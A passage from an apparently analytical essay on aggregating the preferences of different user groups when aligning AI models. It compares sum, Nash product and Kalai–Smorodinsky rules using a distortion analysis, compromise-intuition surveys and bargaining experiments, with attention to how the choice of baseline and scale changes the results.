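The rank-based rules clearly beat the sum and the minimum, but those two were applied to the raw returns. The same rescaling would have made them independent of units and zeros, and would have turned the minimum into the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with d at the worst outcomes. No rule in the comparison maximised the rescaled Nash welfare directly, although such a rule would by definition match or beat every entry in the Nash welfare columns. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using raw returns, but it doesn't show that ranks are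 better than a well-placed d.

### Comparing each group with its own best

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, judge a policy by how close each group of users gets to the best it could have had. They define a group's *distortion* as

(average utility under the group's best fixed lottery) / (average utility under the learned policy),

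where a lottery assigns a probability to each response and must stay close to a reference. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as under its own best lottery. One divided by the distortion is the fraction used in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, with d at zero utility and the best lottery supplying the ideal point.

The GLHF algorithm takes one comparison from each user and gives different lotteries to users in different groups, which may overlap. It looks for a policy that no fixed lottery beats in many more comparisons than it loses, within any group. Because the policy can tell users apart, distortion can fall below 1. For example, if half of a group likes only one response and the other half likes only another, any fixed lottery gives an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that recognises the two halves can give 1.

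The guarantee assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the same reliability factor β. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most about

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1),

which is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.07 for β = 4. No method can guarantee less in the worst case. The bound gets worse as choices become more consistent, because someone who always picks the better response reveals nothing about how much better it is. It improves towards 1 for groups whose members share a favourite response.

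The choice of zero doesn't affect the policy GLHF learns, and the choice of unit doesn't affect distortion, the measure of the policy's success. Adding a constant to a user's utilities doesn't change any comparison, so GLHF learns the same policy. Multiplying them by a constant while β stays fixed makes the user's choices more or less consistent, which can change the policy. Distortion is a ratio, so multiplying all of a group's utilities by the same number cancels out, but adding a constant doesn't. If a group gets 0.50 and could have had 0.64, its distortion is 1.28. Adding 1 to every utility changes that to 1.64/1.50, or about 1.09.

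If users always choose the option they prefer, β is infinite and the comparisons reveal only rankings. The learned policy then doesn't depend on units or zeros, but the bound is also infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee.

Brodkey and colleagues ran their main experiments in this setting, and GLHF still did well. In one, 3,369 people had rated four coffees, and GLHF was given one simulated choice from each person in the training data. The distortion of the worst-off of six groups averaged 1.08 under GLHF, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback, which gives everyone the same lottery, and 1.12 when the coffee was chosen at random. In the other, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and the corresponding figures were 1.07, 1.36 and 1.74. All of these numbers depend on which rating counts as zero.

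## Do people judge the product a better compromise than the sum?

Axioms are one way to choose between the sum and the product. Another is to ask people which compromises they prefer, as Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) did in *Intuitions of Compromise*. They told participants that a local health department wanted advice on three proposals, each of which would affect three groups of equal size, and asked which was the best compromise. Depending on the version, the proposals shortened the wait for an appointment, shortened the journey, made visits cheaper or lengthened people's lives. In one example, the three groups would get these benefits:

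| Proposal | Benefits | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1, 101, 101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | **132,651** |

In the main experiment, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. Some participants saw only the numbers, while others also saw charts. One chart showed each proposal as bars whose total area matched the sum, and another showed it as a box whose volume matched the product. Each condition had 216 answers to scenarios in which the two rules disagreed. The last column covers other scenarios, in which both rules recommended the same proposal.

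| Charts | Product's choice | Sum's choice | Neither | Followed both rules when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **116** (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) | 42% |
| Area | **165** (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) | 73% |
| Volume | **145** (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) | 64% |
| Both | **158** (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) | 76% |

The product's choice was the most popular in every condition. The charts don't seem to have pushed people towards the rule they illustrated, since the product's choice got more votes with the area chart, which depicts the sum, than with the volume chart.

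The answers without charts are harder to interpret, because only 42% of them followed both rules when the rules agreed, and guessing would have given 33%. Many of these participants were probably confused by the numbers or using some other rule. The participants were also an unusual group, American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who had passed a chart-reading test that four out of five people failed. But a second test, with benefits from 1 to 101 and no charts, showed the same preference for the product.

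Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models from 2023 and early 2024. Without hints, GPT-4 picked the option with the highest product in 63 of 72 answers and never picked the one with the highest sum. But when one option had both the highest product and the highest sum, GPT-4 picked it in only 16 of 40 answers, even though it could calculate both when asked. Claude 3 did much the same. Models have changed so much since then that these results are mainly of historical interest.

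### Other rules that fit the same choices

With only the values 1, 51 and 101, the sum and the product can have different outright winners in just one case. One option gives 101 to two groups and 1 to the third, which has the higher sum, and the other gives all three groups 51, which has the higher product. The main experiment therefore tested little more than whether people would leave one group with almost nothing to get a larger total.

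A rule that maximizes the benefit to the worst-off group would also choose 51 for everyone. Moore and colleagues compared this minimum rule with the product and report a strong preference for the product. But with these three values, the two rules differ only when the minimum rule leaves a tie. For example, it ranks (51, 51, 51) and (51, 101, 101) equally, although the second is better for two groups and worse for none. Leximin, which breaks such ties, ranks every combination of these values as the product does. The comparison also included scenarios with more varied benefits, which are a better test.

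They also tried a sum with a penalty for inequality. For groups of equal size, it scores a proposal as

(1 − α) × average benefit − α × average gap between two groups,

where α runs from 0, which gives the plain sum, to 1, which ignores the total altogether. Where this rule and the product disagreed, participants preferred the product's choice. But at α = 0.2 and α = 0.3 the two rules never disagreed in the main experiment's scenarios. At 0.3, for instance, proposal three scores 35.7 and proposal two scores 27.4. A moderate dislike of inequality therefore explains people's choices as well as the product does.

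### How often do the rules disagree?

The sum and the product disagreed in 0.8% of all the scenarios that Moore and colleagues could build from the values 1, 51 and 101, and in 17% of scenarios with values drawn from the whole range. They also looked at three existing data sets. The rules disagreed in 0.7% of cases from the Moral Machine, a worldwide survey about whom a self-driving car should save, and in 1% of cases from NLPositionality, which collects moral ratings from different demographic groups.

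The third data set, Value Kaleidoscope, lists the values that bear on an everyday dilemma, how relevant each one is, and how likely it is to support or oppose the action. Moore and colleagues report 15% for it, but the counts printed beside that figure, 1,521 out of 98,694, come to 1.5%.

These shares depend on where zero is set. In Value Kaleidoscope, Moore and colleagues add 1 to every probability because they consider the product degenerate for numbers below one. Only zeros and negative numbers cause problems, though, and adding 1 can change which option has the largest product.

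In one example, a man called Owen wants to send flowers to his friend's girlfriend in the friend's name. The sum comes out against this, while the product comes out in favor. Recalculating from the printed figures, after correcting an apparent misprint in one row, shows that adding 10 instead of 1 would make the product come out against it too.

### Would people still choose the product from another baseline?

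Moore and colleagues are inconsistent about the baseline in their experiment. One footnote sets the disagreement point at one, while another counts gains from zero, as does their formula, which multiplies the raw numbers. The product is larger for (51, 51, 51) than for (1, 101, 101) with either baseline, but the choice of baseline can change the ranking of other pairs. For example, (2, 100, 100) beats (20, 30, 30) by 20,000 to 18,000 when gains are measured from zero, but loses by 9,801 to 15,979 when they are measured from one.

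The larger issue is that every number described an improvement. "No change" was an obvious zero, and participants could accept it without thinking about it. Suppose we raise every value in the first example by 1,000:

| Proposal | Benefits | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,001, 1,101, 1,101 | **1,213,413,201** |
| Three | 1,051, 1,051, 1,051 | 1,160,935,651 |

The product is now highest for the same proposal as the sum. Even adding 30 is enough, because 31 × 131 × 131 is slightly more than 81 × 81 × 81. If the benefits were extra years of life and everyone had 30 years left without the proposals, the product would be highest for proposal three when the survey listed years gained and for proposal two when it listed years remaining, although the proposals would be the same.

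Adding 1,000 to every benefit would also help explain why people chose as they did. The sum with an inequality penalty would still pick proposal three, since the change raises all the averages equally and leaves the gaps unchanged. If people still chose proposal three, that would suggest that they dislike gaps, or that they mentally subtract the 1,000 before comparing. Moore and colleagues didn't run this test.

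Their results therefore support multiplying gains when everyone accepts the same baseline, but not multiplying raw learned rewards, whose zero point is arbitrary. They also provide little evidence about scale invariance, because all three groups' benefits were in the same unit within each scenario. Nobody had to weigh days of waiting for one group against dollars for another, as a developer must weigh helpfulness against safety.

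### What people do when they bargain

Moore and colleagues know of only one earlier experiment that examined both rules. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) had students at the University of Michigan play a bargaining game for lottery tickets. Two players each demanded a number of tickets without seeing the other's demand. Both got what they asked for if the demands were compatible and nothing otherwise, so the disagreement point was always (0, 0).

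Each group of 12 students first played ten practice games against computer opponents, which steered the group towards one of four solutions. The students then played 40 games against each other. The table gives the distance, in tickets, between the solution and the groups' typical demands:

| Solution used in practice | Tickets for the two players | Distance in first real games | Distance in last games |
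|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.1, 4.1 | 0.71 | 2.64 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8, 3.4 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Nash | 8.4, 2.9 | 0.41 | **0.13** |
| Largest sum | 9.9, 2.1 | 0.98 | 1.55 |

Groups that started near the Nash solution stayed there, while those that started near equal gains or the largest sum moved away. The largest sum was also the hardest to establish during practice.

This doesn't mean that the students thought the Nash solution was fair. Demands that were slightly too large sometimes succeeded, and under these rules a player could usually gain by moving away from equal gains or the largest sum. The typical student took such opportunities, even when they were worth only fractions of a penny. But the Nash solution wasn't the only stable outcome. Groups that practised equal gains ended up close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and had little reason to move further.

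When Binmore and colleagues asked the students afterwards what a fair division would be, the typical answer in each group was close to what that group had ended up doing. If a few dozen games can shape people's sense of fairness this much, survey answers may also reflect the arrangements respondents are used to.

Later experiments varied the payoffs and the disagreement point. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020), pairs of participants in Paris and Tokyo had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned real money. Across 12 situations, the two participants' farms differed in how many eggs each hen laid, how heavily large harvests were taxed and how many hens each would get without a deal.

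Under a scale-invariant rule, doubling the eggs per hen on one untaxed farm wouldn't change how the pair divided the hens. Participants instead tended towards equal earnings, which were the most common agreement. In five of the situations, equal earnings left one side worse off than no deal, but a significant share of pairs still agreed to them. They rarely did so when that side would have given up 62% or more of its fallback. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both predicted the agreements poorly.

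These results are evidence against scale invariance as a description of how people bargain over money. They are weaker evidence against using it for learned rewards, because the participants could see both sides' earnings in one currency, while helpfulness and safety have no common unit.

The baseline also mattered less than the theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had people divide a fixed sum while their disagreement payoffs, the amounts they would get without a deal, changed from round to round. An extra dollar of disagreement payoff raised a person's share of the deal by roughly 25 cents, instead of the 50 that the Nash solution predicts.

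### What outsiders think is fair

The judgements of outsiders are closer to what Moore and colleagues measured, because bargainers have their own interests to protect. Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, described everyday situations to about 3,000 Americans. In one, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam a cheap watch. One of them must climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has more to lose if they can't agree, which weakens his bargaining position. In situations like this, participants thought it more appropriate for the person in the stronger position to ask the other to do the unpleasant job.

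People's judgements therefore take some account of what happens without a deal, as the Nash product does. However, they depended on who was in the stronger position but apparently not on the size of the advantage, which would matter under the Nash product.

Judgements about money fit the theory more closely. *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions* (Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, 2025) reports that when two parties had to reach a deal, outsiders thought the morally best split favoured the advantaged party, and that classic bargaining models precisely predicted by how much. *Hard bargains and even splits* found the same among 6,304 people in nine countries.

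Outsiders don't all use the same rule, though. In *Modeling fairness judgments of splits between multiple parties*, 378 participants chose fair divisions among 2 to 18 people. A proportional split best described about half of the participants, the Nash solution 40%, and equal shares fewer than 10%. The 40% may not have been multiplying gains, because when people divide a fixed amount of money, the Nash solution gives everyone the same gain over their fallback.

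Both studies of money splits by outsiders also included a case where a donor decided how to divide the money, so nobody had to agree. In that case participants reversed their judgements and favoured equality or the disadvantaged party. A developer who trains one model for several groups of users is more like the donor, since the groups don't have to agree before training starts. People who judge such a model may therefore object to using the current model's rewards as the disagreement point, since that favours the groups the current model already serves well.
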